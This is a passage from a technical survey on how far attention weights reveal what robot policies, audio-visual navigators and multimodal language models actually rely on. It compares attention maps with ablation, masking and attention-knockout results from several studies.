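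Many robot policies receive the robot's state as a separate token, so its attention weight is easy to read off. *FlowScope* (Han, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured this weight in policies that control a surgical robot as it picks up a suture needle. In these policies, a four-layer encoder processes 1,369 image tokens together with one token for the position of the instruments and one spare token. A decoder then reads the encoder's output, using one query for each future action.

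The researchers trained three versions of the policy, one from scratch and two pretrained on recordings of real operations. One pretrained version learned to predict the surgeon's recorded movements, and the other learned to predict how points in the scene would move in three dimensions. The table shows success over 50 trials, after further training on robot demonstrations. A trial succeeded if the robot picked up the needle within three attempts.

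| Pretraining | Image tokens' attention to robot state | Action queries' attention to robot state | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.21% | 54% |
| Surgeon's movements | 21.3% | 0.71% | 60% |
| 3D motion of the scene | 7.9% | 0.10% | 90% |

After the first stage alone, 24.5 per cent of the image tokens' attention in the policy pretrained on movements went to the state token. The robot's state would look like the policy's most important single input in a chart of the image tokens' attention, although the policy would seem almost to ignore it in a chart of the action queries' attention.

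The number of tokens explains part of the apparent gap between these figures. If attention were spread evenly over all 1,371 tokens, each would get 0.07 per cent, so the action queries' 0.71 per cent is about ten times an even share and the image tokens' 21.3 per cent is nearly 300 times.

The larger figure also matters for the actions, because the action queries read the image tokens after these have absorbed the robot's state. Attention rollout gives a rough estimate of how much of the state the image tokens absorb. The estimate assumes that attention supplies half of each new vector, that 21.3 per cent of that half comes from the state token in each of four layers, and that the state token doesn't change. About 36 per cent of each image token would then come from the robot's state, and an action query would receive about fifty times as much of the state through the image tokens as it does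 directly. Rollout probably overstates the mixing, as it did for BERT, but even if attention supplied only a tenth of each new vector, the indirect amount would be more than ten times the direct one.

Han and colleagues conclude that pretraining on the surgeon's movements taught the policy a shortcut, which is to predict the next movement from the instruments' current position without attending closely to the needle. Pretraining on the scene's motion could not teach this shortcut, because the state input was zero throughout that stage.

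The attention figures do not track success, although the shortcut is plausible. The policy trained from scratch gives the state token about as much attention as the best policy but succeeds far less often. The policy with nearly three times as much attention on the state does slightly better than the one trained from scratch, though a gap of three trials in 50 could be chance. Lower attention to the robot's state therefore does not by itself explain why the best policy did better. A probe for the needle's depth fits the results better, since it was most accurate on the best policy's internal vectors. The researchers left the decisive control, pretraining on the surgeon's movements with the state hidden, to future work.

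In the heat maps, the best policy's action queries attend mainly to the needle, while those of the policy pretrained on movements attend to the left instrument, which stays still during this task. The researchers say the maps show "where the policies read from, not what their actions depend on". They also note that they scaled each map to its own maximum, which limits comparison between policies.

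### Early and late entry of the robot's state

Where the robot's state enters a policy also determines which attention maps it can change. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model in which one network processes the images and the instruction and another generates the actions. They supplied the same state in several ways, two of which differ mainly in timing. In the early design, state tokens join the image and instruction tokens, which can all attend to them. In the late design, state tokens appear only in the action network, next to the action tokens.

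To trace the state's effects, the researchers ran each trained policy twice in each of 180 situations from 45 kitchen tasks, once with the true state and once with the state's vectors set to zero. The image, instruction and random noise were the same in both runs. In the early design with one frame of state, zeroing the state shifted 17.3 per cent of the instruction tokens' attention to the image between patches and changed the image tokens' vectors by 19.6 per cent of their length. With eight frames of state, the figures were 22.0 and 26.2 per cent.

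In the late design both figures were necessarily zero, because the network finishes processing the image and the instruction before it reads the state. In the early design, therefore, a heat map of attention from words to image also depends on the position of the robot's arm. Some of the change may come from the unfamiliar zeros themselves.

In the navigator, global broadcast is an early entry for memory, and the memory key is a late one.

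Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the state moved the predicted action and whether it moved it in the right direction. They took the gap between the action without state and the expert's action, and compared it with the change that the state produced. The averages were as follows:

| State input | Size of the change, relative to the gap | Cosine with the direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
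| Early, one frame | 0.297 | 0.245 |
| Late, one frame | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| Late, eight frames | 0.382 | 0.270 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that the change pointed straight at the expert's action. If a change of relative size $m$ has cosine $c$, the remaining gap is $\sqrt{1+m^2-2mc}$ times the original. For the late design with eight frames, that gives 0.97, so an action with these average values would end up about 3 per cent closer to the expert's. With one late frame it would end up no closer, although the state had moved it by 17 per cent of the gap, so a policy can depend noticeably on a source without gaining much from it.

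To test the value of history, the researchers ran the policies on 20 longer tasks, each combining two or three steps such as placing items and closing a cabinet. The policy with no state succeeded in 28.4 per cent of attempts. Increasing the history from one frame to eight raised success from 28.2 to 39.0 per cent in the late design, but in the early design success was 34.4 per cent with one frame and 33.8 per cent with eight.

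Eight frames also give the policy eight tokens instead of one, and the extra tokens might help by themselves. To test this, the researchers trained another late-entry policy in which all eight tokens repeated the current state. It succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts. Of the 10.8 percentage points gained with eight frames, about 2.6 therefore came from the extra tokens and 8.2 from the order of past states. Attention weights could not have separated these two effects, because the policy might attend just as strongly to eight identical tokens.

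Like the navigator's baseline, this control is a separately trained agent, so it can't show how any one policy uses its history. Most of the researchers' comparisons also rely on one training run. The state includes the robot base's position in the room, so part of the benefit could come from knowing where the robot has been rather than how its arm has been moving.

In a test on single-step tasks with histories of up to 96 frames, performance fell at the longer lengths, most of all for turning knobs and pressing switches. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier work in which policies trained by imitation learned to continue their own recent movements instead of responding to the scene. Heavy attention to past states could reflect either this habit or useful memory, and an attention map would not show which.

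### Joints that attend to each other and to the image

Attention to a single token for the whole robot can't show which joint matters. *ACiT* (Wu, Guan and Yang, 2026) gives each of a two-armed robot's 14 joints its own token, built from that joint's last eight positions. The joint tokens first attend to each other, then each one queries the image tokens. The policy uses the results to produce a separate path for each joint.

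The maps from the first step were sparse, with most of the attention on a few pairs of joints, including some that linked the left arm to the right. In the second step, attention went to objects relevant to the task, such as the bottle that a gripper was about to take, or a shoe to be lifted and the box it would go in. Wu and colleagues describe these as the objects that a joint's motion depends on.

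They then trained policies with parts removed. Without attention between joints, average success fell from 62.7 to 57.0 per cent on six simulated two-arm tasks, and from 79.0 to 69.3 per cent on a set of one-arm tasks. The six-task average varied by only about 0.6 points between training runs, so the first drop is probably real. These results show that attention between joints helps, but not that the particular pairs in the map matter most. Testing that would require blocking the pairs with large weights in a trained policy and comparing the drop in success with the drop from blocking the same number of other pairs.

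The second attention step is a simple version of the navigator's puzzle. Its keys and values all come from the image, so vision gets 100 per cent of the weight for every joint, whatever the policy has learned. But a residual connection adds to the result each joint's own token, which holds the joint's recent history. The history therefore reaches the action without any attention weight in this step, and it affects performance. Policies with one frame of history did worst, those with eight did best or tied for best, and those with sixteen did slightly worse than those with eight.

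The network forms each joint token as a weighted sum of the eight positions, using learned weights, plus a fixed vector that identifies the joint. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly how much of the token comes from the current position and how much from each earlier one, which the navigator's GRU does not allow. This split holds only until the joints attend to each other, because each token then also contains the histories of other joints.

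## Reading the balance between sound, sight and touch

An agent with several senses combines them in a fusion step, which often multiplies each sense by a learned weight. Researchers read these weights as a measure of how much the agent relies on each sense at a given moment. That interpretation fails if a weight doesn't scale one sense alone. The direct check is to remove or corrupt a sense and see how the agent's behavior changes.

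### A robot with a camera, a microphone and a touch sensor

*See, Hear, and Feel* (2022) describes a robot arm with touch sensors on its fingertips, a camera facing it, and a contact microphone on the object it is working on. In one task, the robot pushes a peg into a base whose walls hide a bump. The bump may be slanted and hard, slanted and soft, or flat and on one of two sides, and the robot has to respond differently to each. In the other task, it pours 40 g of beads out of a cup that holds 60 or 100 g.

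The policy receives the last six observations from each sense, which cover three seconds. It turns them into 18 tokens that attend to one another, and then chooses a movement. It learned by imitating people who controlled the robot from a keyboard.

The researchers added up the attention on each sense and plotted it over one test trial of each task. In the packing trial, which used the hard slanted bump, attention was mostly on vision while the robot lined up the peg. It moved to sound and touch when the peg hit the bump, which the camera couldn't see, and returned to vision once the peg was past it. In the pouring trial, attention moved from vision to sound and touch as the beads fell, and was mainly on sound when the robot had to stop pouring.

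The researchers also trained versions of the policy that lacked one or two senses. They ran ten trials on each type of bump and measured pouring by the average error in the weight of beads.

| Senses | Hard slanted | Soft slanted | Flat, back | Flat, left | Pouring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40.9 g |
| Vision and sound | 8 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 15.2 g |
| Vision and touch | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 g |
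| Sound and touch | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 g |

These results support part of the attention plot. With vision and touch but no sound, the robot failed every trial on the hard slanted bump and passed every trial on the soft one, as expected if it couldn't tell them apart and always treated the bump as soft. Attention to sound at the moment of contact therefore makes sense. The return to vision at the end also makes sense, because the version with only sound and touch, which used a scripted rule to line up the peg, usually got past the hard bump but then failed to push the peg down once both signals had stopped.

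The evidence on touch is weaker. Attention moved to both sound and touch when the peg hit the hard bump, but the version without touch still succeeded in eight of ten trials there. A difference of two trials could be chance. In pouring, removing touch hurt performance more than removing sound, although sound got most of the attention at the end. Touch may matter earlier, when the robot decides how far to tilt the cup. Errors measured over a whole episode can't show which sense mattered at which stage.

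The reduced versions are separately trained agents, like the navigator's baseline, and the paper reports no test that removes a sense from the full policy. One such test would mute the microphone for half a second, around first contact in some trials and while the peg is still in the air in others. If the plot describes what the policy relies on, only muting around first contact should cause failures.

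"Attention to vision" also includes attention to images up to three seconds old. After the peg disappears behind the wall, the policy could still attend to an earlier frame in which the peg was visible, and the plot would show this as attention to vision.

### Fusion in audio-visual navigators

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Pay Self-Attention to Audio-Visual Navigation*, trained an agent to chase a moving sound source through scanned buildings. The agent joins 512 numbers that describe the image and 512 that describe the sound into one vector, then applies attention to that vector. The design is meant to set the relative contribution of sound and sight, but the agent has no single weight for either.

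To measure how much each sense influenced the agent's actions, the researchers replaced the image or the sound with random noise and recorded how much the log probabilities of the actions shifted. They plotted the results for audio and vision as bars at three moments in each of two episodes. The relative heights of the bars change along the route, and the researchers conclude that the agent adjusts how much it relies on each sense according to its surroundings.

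The bars come from corrupting a sense, so they are better evidence of dependence than attention weights are. But they don't show that the attention step does the re-weighting, because an agent that joined the two vectors without attention would also react more to the image at some moments than at others. A large bar may also occur only because random noise is unlike anything the agent encountered in training.

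The paper's success rates give a rougher picture over many episodes. In the Replica set of buildings, an agent with depth images and sound caught the target in 81.2 per cent of episodes when all the sounds were familiar from training, and in 35.8 per cent when the sounds were new. A separately trained agent with no images caught it in 70.3 per cent of episodes with familiar sounds. The researchers did not train an agent without sound, but success fell by about 45 points with new sounds and by only about 11 without images, which suggests that the agent depends heavily on what it hears.

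Wang, Yu and Ren (2026), in *Residual Cross-Modal Fusion Networks for Audio-Visual Navigation*, reached a different conclusion about Replica from two learned coefficients. Their network, published in January 2026, first averages transformed versions of the visual vector $v$ and the audio vector $a$, and then adds some of the average back to each:

$$h=\tfrac12\big(U_v(v)+U_a(a)\big)$$
$$\hat v=\tanh\big(\text{LN}(v)+\beta_v h\big),\qquad \hat a=\tanh\big(\text{LN}(a)+\beta_a h\big)$$

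Here $U_v$ and $U_a$ are small learned networks and LN is layer normalisation. The coefficients $\beta_v$ and $\beta_a$ are single numbers learned in training and fixed during each episode. In Replica, $\beta_a$ fell late in training, but in Matterport3D, a larger set of buildings, the two coefficients remained balanced. The researchers infer that vision comes to dominate in Replica, which they call synthetic, while agents need both senses in complex real buildings.

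The equations don't support that reading of $\beta_a$. The coefficient scales how much of the shared vector $h$, which is part sight and part sound, the network adds to the sound vector, not the sound vector itself. Suppose $\beta_a$ is 0 and $\beta_v$ is 0.4. Then $\hat a$ is the unmixed sound vector, and $\hat v$ is the visual vector plus 0.2 of transformed sight and 0.2 of transformed sound. The later layers receive the whole sound vector and some extra sound in the visual one. A fall in $\beta_a$ means that the network adds less of $h$ to the sound vector, so the agent may still rely heavily on sound.

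The network's results are also hard to explain if it navigates by sight alone. Its success rate in Replica was 93.1 per cent when the target was a telephone, and 55.7 per cent when the target made a sound absent from the training data. The two figures come from different training sets, but the success rate of a policy that had stopped using sound should not fall so much when the sound changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent memorizes Replica's small, regular layouts, but they tested it in scenes that were not used in training.

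The contrast between synthetic and real buildings is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues describe Replica as built from accurate scans of apartments, offices and hotels. *Iterative Residual Cross-Attention Mechanism* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that professional scanning equipment captured it. If so, Replica and Matterport3D both consist of scanned real places, and any difference between them has more to do with size, layout and scan quality. Replica has 18 environments and Matterport3D has 85.

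Nobody checked the coefficients by removing a sense. The ablation replaced the network with a version that lacked the two coefficients and the steps around them. Success with the telephone fell from 93.1 to 84.9 per cent in Replica and from 70.3 to 65.9 per cent in Matterport3D, which shows that this part of the network helps. The closest test of the coefficients was a blind agent that chased a moving telephone. Without images, its success fell by 9 points in Replica and 5 in Matterport3D, and its path efficiency fell by 0.07 and 0.15. Sight therefore matters more in Replica when measured by success, but more in Matterport3D when measured by path efficiency.

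A third navigator uses sound to direct sight. In *Audio-Guided Visual Perception for Audio-Visual Navigation*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe audio as the query and image regions as the keys and values, so the weights would map where the sound makes the agent look. But their printed formula reverses these roles, with vision as the query and audio as the key and value. Under the formula, the weights show which moments of sound each image region draws on. Anyone plotting these weights would need to check which version the code uses.

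The paper has no attention maps and no test with a sense removed. When the agent used depth images, removing the guidance step lowered success with the telephone sound from 94.6 to 80.1 per cent in Replica and from 90.2 to 69.6 per cent in Matterport3D. Removing the self-attention within each sense instead lowered success in Matterport3D slightly more, to 66.1 per cent. The guidance step is clearly useful, but these figures can't show that it points the agent at the source of the sound. Swapping the sound for one from the opposite side of the room, while keeping the image unchanged, would show whether the weights on the image shift to that side too.

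The 2025 study of an iterative network that replaces both fusion and recurrent memory has a similar gap, because its designers removed modules from the network but never tested it without one of the senses. They read attention heat maps as the correlation between visual and audio features, and found that it grew with the number of decoder layers, up to six. But vectors from two senses may also become more alike because they encode the same information, which doesn't show that the agent uses either sense well.

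### Weights with a known right answer

In all of these agents, nobody knows what the correct balance between the senses would have been. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues avoid this problem by damaging the inputs themselves. Their model is a global workspace that fuses several descriptions of the same thing into one vector:

$$z=\tanh\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big)$$

Each $g_i$ is the encoded version of one modality, and the attention weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. The classifier's only input is $z$, since no recurrent memory or residual connection carries a modality past the fusion step. A modality with zero weight adds nothing to $z$, but it can still affect the answer by changing how the other modalities share the weight, because the mechanism computes its query from an equal mixture of all the modalities.

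The researchers used a dataset of simple geometric shapes, each with an image, a text and a list of attributes, and a dataset of films, each with a poster and a synopsis. They first trained the workspace and its classifiers on clean data and froze them. Then they corrupted two of the three inputs for each shape, or one of the two for each film, and trained only the attention mechanism, which has 4,544 parameters for the shapes. Because everything else was frozen, any gain in accuracy had to come from better attention weights.

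A modality's weight fell as the damage to it increased, with a correlation of −0.64 for shapes and −0.29 for films. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in weight that the level of damage accounts for, which is about 41 per cent for shapes and only 9 per cent for films. The weaker result for films is unsurprising because even the heaviest damage reduced performance by only 7 per cent, so shifting weight away from the damaged modality could have helped only a little. For shapes, the heaviest noise reduced accuracy to chance.

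To check whether the choice of weights mattered, the researchers also tested a baseline with random weights, which did much worse on the shapes. In a harder test, they trained the mechanism with one modality always corrupted, then sometimes made that modality the only clean one. Accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points, whereas performance collapsed with random weights. The mechanism had therefore learned to recognize a clean signal rather than to avoid a particular modality.

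This is the strongest case here for taking fusion weights at face value, but it covers static pairs of data and an easy question, since a damaged input should get less weight than a clean one. The right split between two clean inputs is still unknown. In an agent, the effect of a known fault also has to be distinguished from the effect of memory. The global workspace navigator keeps attending to audio after the sound stops, which looks like a mistake unless the audio vector still holds something the agent heard earlier.

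### Sound in audio-visual language models

The gap between attention weights and actual influence is easier to measure in language models that take in video and sound, because researchers can block attention inside them and see the effect in the text the models generate. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues did this in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (April 2026). They studied captioning, and none of the models controls a body. But the models put video, audio and text tokens into one sequence, much as vision-language-action models do with images and instructions.

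The researchers asked their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 billion parameters, to describe the sights and sounds in 500 short clips. Half of the clips had their own soundtrack, and the other half had one from an unrelated clip. For example, a video of a bird on a wire had the sound of a man talking over running water. Another language model scored each caption from 0 to 1 for sound and for vision, and its scores for sound had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. The captions scored 60 per cent for sound on the matched clips and 23 per cent on the swapped ones.

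The researchers then tracked which tokens the model attended to as it generated each word of the caption. Audio tokens got 40 to 50 per cent of the attention in layers 0 to 5 and almost none in later layers. Video tokens gained attention through the middle layers and got 20 to 40 per cent in layers 15 to 30. Instruction tokens got most of the rest, 60 to 100 per cent, although they were the fewest. These ranges are approximate, since 60 and 50 per cent in the same layer would add up to more than 100. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the model relies on sound mainly in the first few layers and on video later.

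To test this, they blocked attention from the caption to either all the audio tokens or all the video tokens. They did this in nine consecutive layers at a time, moving the window through the network, and asked for separate descriptions of the sights and the sounds.

| Description | Soundtrack | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you see | Matched | No real change | About 10% worse |
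| What you hear | Matched | About 10% worse | About 10% worse |
| What you see | Swapped | No real change | About 40% worse in the last layers |
| What you hear | Swapped | Up to 50% worse in the last layers | About 50% better in the last layers |

On swapped clips, where the picture gave no help, blocking audio lowered the score by up to half. Blocking it in the last layers, where audio gets almost no attention, did the most damage. Blocking it in the early layers, where audio gets the most attention, did much less. On matched clips, blocking audio barely hurt even when the task was to describe the sound, because the model could look at a dog and write that it heard barking. Testing only matched clips would have wrongly suggested that audio doesn't matter, in agreement with its near-zero attention in most layers.

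Such a small weight could have such a large effect for several reasons. The average covers every word of a caption, but only a few words name sounds. If 3 words in an 80-word caption each gave audio half of their attention and the rest gave none, the average would be about 2 per cent. The audio tokens may also have long or distinctive value vectors by then. The softmax's redistribution of the freed weight to other tokens probably isn't the cause, since blocking something with 2 per cent of the weight frees very little.

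Blocking video, by contrast, frees a lot of attention. Suppose video has 30 per cent of the attention in a deep layer, audio 1 per cent and text 69 per cent. With video blocked, audio's share rises to 1.4 per cent and text's to 98.6 per cent. The improvement in describing sounds could come partly from this extra weight on audio and partly from the removal of misleading pictures. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but either way the video was keeping the model from using sound that could have helped. Selvakumar and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and a weaker one in MiniCPM-o 2.6.

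The researchers also looked inside the model for the sounds missing from its captions. They used the logit lens, which applies a language model's final step, the one that turns a vector into a word, to vectors from earlier layers. For the audio tokens, it produced words such as "drill", "engine" and "horse", some of them in Chinese. The words became meaningful mostly in the last five layers, well after the layers where the caption's attention to audio peaked. Judged by these words, the model's internal understanding of the sounds was 61.4 per cent, compared with 23 per cent when judged by its captions for the swapped clips. In MiniCPM-o 2.6 the figures were 75.4 and 22.1 per cent.

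That gap is probably real, but the two scores measure different things. The internal score is a form of recall. It measures whether the right sounds appear among the words decoded from the audio tokens, and a clip's many tokens give it many chances to match. The caption score also penalizes invented sounds. A caption that mentioned the siren but invented a barking dog would lose marks, while extra words in the decoded list would barely lower the internal score. Like other probes, the logit lens can't show whether the model uses the information it decodes. The blocking experiment connects the two scores by showing that more of that information reaches the caption when the pictures are blocked.

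Selvakumar and colleagues think the bias towards vision comes from training. They gave the audio-visual model's partial captions to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that processes video but not audio, and had it predict the next word. For words that describe sounds, its first choice matched the audio-visual model's word 66 per cent of the time, and that word was among its top three 85 per cent of the time. This overstates how little the sound contributes, because the earlier words of the caption may already indicate the sound. For example, a video-only model can guess "speaking" after "a child is". Still, when a video of a helicopter was paired with the sound of a crying baby, the audio-visual model's caption described a "clear and distinct" helicopter sound, and the video-only model predicted those words too.

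### Token counts and shares of attention

The shares in the captioning study are totals over tokens, so they depend on token counts. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (Park, Li and Qiu, September 2026) has figures that show how much this matters. Park, Li and Qiu studied language models that answer questions about recordings, to find out whether they could delete audio tokens early in the network to save computation, as engineers do with image tokens.

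The researchers measured the share of the text's attention that went to each kind of input in the second layer of Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model. The last column divides that share by the typical number of tokens for that input. It is approximate because the token counts for images and video come from separate samples.

| Input | Median tokens | Share of attention | Share per 100 tokens |
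|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1,170 | 16.2% | 1.4% |
| Images | 286 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Video | 1,728 | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Speech receives 4.5 times as much attention as images by total share, but almost the same amount per token. It receives about 4 times as much attention as video by total share and about 6 times as much per token. Whether speech receives disproportionate attention therefore depends on the modality it is compared with and on whether attention is measured in total or per token.

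The three inputs also came from different tasks, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They gave three models the same 40 reading passages with the same questions, as speech, as a picture of a printed page, or as plain text.

| Model | Passage given as | Median tokens | Share of attention | Share per 100 tokens | Correct answers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, 30B | Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.87% | 32 |
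| | Page image | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.41% | 31 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.9% | 8.06% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3B | Speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 1.03% | 29 |
| | Page image | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.77% | 30 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.0% | 7.80% | 30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 1.04% | 30 |
| | Page image | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.59% | 31 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech gets more than twice as large a share of attention as the page image, but only about a third more per token. In Phi-4, the two differ little in total share but a lot per token. In Qwen3-Omni (last column), the passage gets six times as much attention when given as text as when given as a picture, but the model uses it hardly any better, answering 33 questions correctly instead of 31.

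The number of tokens is partly an engineering choice. Qwen2.5-Omni turns each second of sound into 25 tokens, and Phi-4 uses 12.5. Suppose each audio token's exponentiated score is 1, and the exponentiated scores of all other tokens sum to 4,500. With 1,125 audio tokens, sound gets 1,125 out of 5,625, or 20 per cent of the attention. If an engineer cuts the same recording into 2,250 tokens with the same scores, sound gets 33 per cent, even though the recording contains no new information and no audio token is scored as more relevant than before.

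Sound's larger share is still real, because the output does contain more of the audio vectors. Extra tokens can also change behaviour a little, as they did when a robot policy received eight copies of its current state. The total share, with vector lengths taken into account, is the right starting point for measuring how much sound goes into the mixture. To judge whether the model favours sound, it is better to divide sound's share by what it would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. Unequal token counts aren't a problem for the robot with the microphone and touch sensor, since each sense supplies six tokens and an even spread gives each a third.

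Neither figure predicts how removing a sense will affect the model. In the captioning model, audio received a small share of attention in the last layers by any count, but blocking it there hurt performance the most.

Comparisons of attention within one sense are more reliable because all the tokens are of the same kind. Park and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict, from the audio encoder's output, how much attention each audio token would get, summed over all the model's layers. They then deleted the tokens with the highest predictions from recordings that the model Voxtral had to transcribe. Deleting 10 per cent of the tokens this way raised the word error rate by 0.53 more than deleting the same number of equally loud tokens. So attention summed over all layers identifies parts of a recording that the model needs.

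A map from one early layer is less reliable. In Qwen3-Omni, the researchers ranked the audio tokens by how much attention they had received from the model's answer by layer 2. This ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking over all 48 layers, so a heat map of sound from the second layer would often highlight different moments from a map of the whole network.

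## Robot policies checked by blocking attention

The experiments on sound blocked attention in captioning models. The outcome is easier to score in a robot policy, because the robot either completes its task or doesn't. VLA-Trace, which Shi and colleagues published in May 2026, blocks attention in two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. It also measures where attention falls in both models, so their attention maps can be compared with the effects of blocking.

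### How images and text reach the action tokens

The two policies arrange their inputs differently. π0.5 has 18 layers. It takes image tokens from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist, followed by the instruction. While the network encodes this context, image and text tokens can attend to each other. Its action network then produces ten future movements together by refining random noise in several steps. The action tokens can attend to both the images and the text.

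OpenVLA has 32 layers, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image comes first, followed by a fixed question about what the robot should do, with the instruction inserted. Text tokens can therefore attend to the image at every layer, but image tokens cannot attend to the text. The network then generates the movement one action token at a time.

Shi and colleagues ran both policies on four suites of ten tasks each in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. LIBERO-10 has long tasks, usually with two steps, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it. The Goal, Spatial and Object suites have shorter tasks that vary the goal, the object's position or the object itself. Neither policy received the robot's joint positions as tokens, so each had to locate the arm visually.

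### Where the action tokens look

At each step of the LIBERO-10 tasks, the researchers averaged the attention from the action tokens to each image patch. The simulator can mark which patches show the robot and which show the objects that matter for the task. The researchers used three measures to compare the attention with the marked patches. Attention mass is the share of image attention that falls on marked patches. Overlap is the number of marked patches among the tenth with the most attention, divided by the number of patches that are marked, in that top tenth, or both. Peak hit is whether the single most attended patch is marked.

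These measures have different baselines. Suppose an image has 256 patches, of which 64 are marked as showing the robot and the objects. An even spread of attention would have a mass of 0.25, and a randomly placed peak would hit a marked patch a quarter of the time. The top tenth of patches by attention is 26 patches. A random map would have an overlap of about 0.08, and even a perfect map, with all 26 on marked patches, would reach only 26/64, or 0.41.

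| Measure, averaged over whole LIBERO-10 runs | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on robot and objects | 59% | 63% |
| Overlap with robot and objects | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Overlap with objects alone | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Peak on robot or objects | 96% | 63% |
| Peak on gripper | 50% | 17% |
| Peak on rest of arm | 33% | 5% |
| Peak on objects | 36% | 42% |

The gap between 96 and 63 per cent arises because OpenVLA's attention peak often lies on its own arm or gripper. π0.5's peak lies on the objects slightly more often than OpenVLA's does, but a reader who saw only the combined figure might conclude that OpenVLA is better at finding what it has to pick up.

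Shi and colleagues also note that overlap is higher for the robot and objects together than for the objects alone, and infer that the policies attend to the whole region where robot and object interact. But the larger region would also raise the overlap of a random map. In the example above, a random map has an overlap of 0.08 with 64 marked patches but about 0.03 with 13.

The difference in mass is less certain than the difference in peaks. For π0.5, the masses on the gripper, arm and objects add up exactly to the combined figure. For OpenVLA, they add up to 70 per cent, but the combined figure is 59. This would happen if some patches showed two regions and the combined figure counted them once. If the two combined figures treat such patches differently, π0.5's small lead may come only from how the patches were counted.

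To see whether attention follows the task, the researchers split each run in half, as a rough stand-in for its two steps. In the stove task, attention moved from the stove to the moka pot. This could mean that the policy tracks which step it is on, or that it attends to whatever is near its gripper. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) found that π0.5's action tokens attend less to the requested object as the gripper gets farther from it, particularly through the wrist camera.

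These figures cover only attention to images. π0.5's action tokens give about 19 per cent of their attention to the wrist camera and 9 per cent to the other camera. Like BERT's separator, a marker at the start of the text has no meaning of its own but receives a lot of attention, between 28 and 45 per cent depending on the group of tokens attending to it. A chart of attention by source would therefore give this marker at least as much weight as the two cameras combined.

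### Hiding the regions on the map

To check whether the policies need the regions they attend to, Shi and colleagues edited the camera images during each task by painting over a region with the background colour, blacking it out or replacing it with a coarse mosaic. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements and receives the robot's joint state as well as images. The table shows the average fall in success rate across the four suites, in percentage points.

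| Region hidden | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object, background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Gripper, background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Robot except gripper, background colour | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Everything else, black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |

These results agree with the attention peaks. OpenVLA, which attends mostly to the robot, loses almost all of its 69.5 per cent average success rate when it cannot attend to the robot. π0.5's success rate falls most when it cannot attend to the target. OpenVLA-OFT can still work without attending to the gripper, probably because the joint state already gives the gripper's position.

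The method of hiding a region mattered as much as the choice of region. Blacking out the gripper lowered π0.5's performance by only 6.7 points, compared with 52.9 for painting it in the background colour. A black shape still shows where the gripper is, so the policy seems to rely on the gripper's position more than its appearance.

Without any masking, π0.5 succeeded in 75.0 per cent of LIBERO-10 episodes in the masking experiment and 93.5 per cent in the blocking experiment below, so the results are comparable only within each experiment.

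### Blocking the connections

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of language models, compares removing an attention head to a genetic knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. Attention knockout is more selective because it leaves the heads and tokens in place.

Shi and colleagues blocked attention in every layer, at two stages. While the network encoded the context, they stopped π0.5's image and text tokens from attending to each other. In OpenVLA, only the text can attend to the image, so they blocked that direction. While the network generated the movement, they stopped the action tokens from attending to the images, the text or parts of the text. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes out of 200 per suite, so a difference of three or four points could easily be chance.

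| Connection blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5** | | | | |
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Actions to images | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions to all text tokens | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Actions to instruction words only | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Actions to start and end markers only | 57.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Images and text to each other | 0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
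| Images and text to each other, and actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| **OpenVLA** | | | | |
| None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Actions to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Actions to all text tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text to images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

π0.5's action tokens give the two images about 28 per cent of their attention, and the policy fails almost completely without it. Losing the instruction words costs it hardly anything, except perhaps on LIBERO-10.

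The researchers also blocked connections in one layer at a time, and in windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers. The windows reduce the risk of a false negative, because a residual connection can carry information past a single blocked layer. The researchers consider a route spread through the network if blocking it in every layer has a severe effect but blocking it in any one window has a mild effect. If blocking it in one narrow window has a severe effect, they consider that window to contain a bottleneck.

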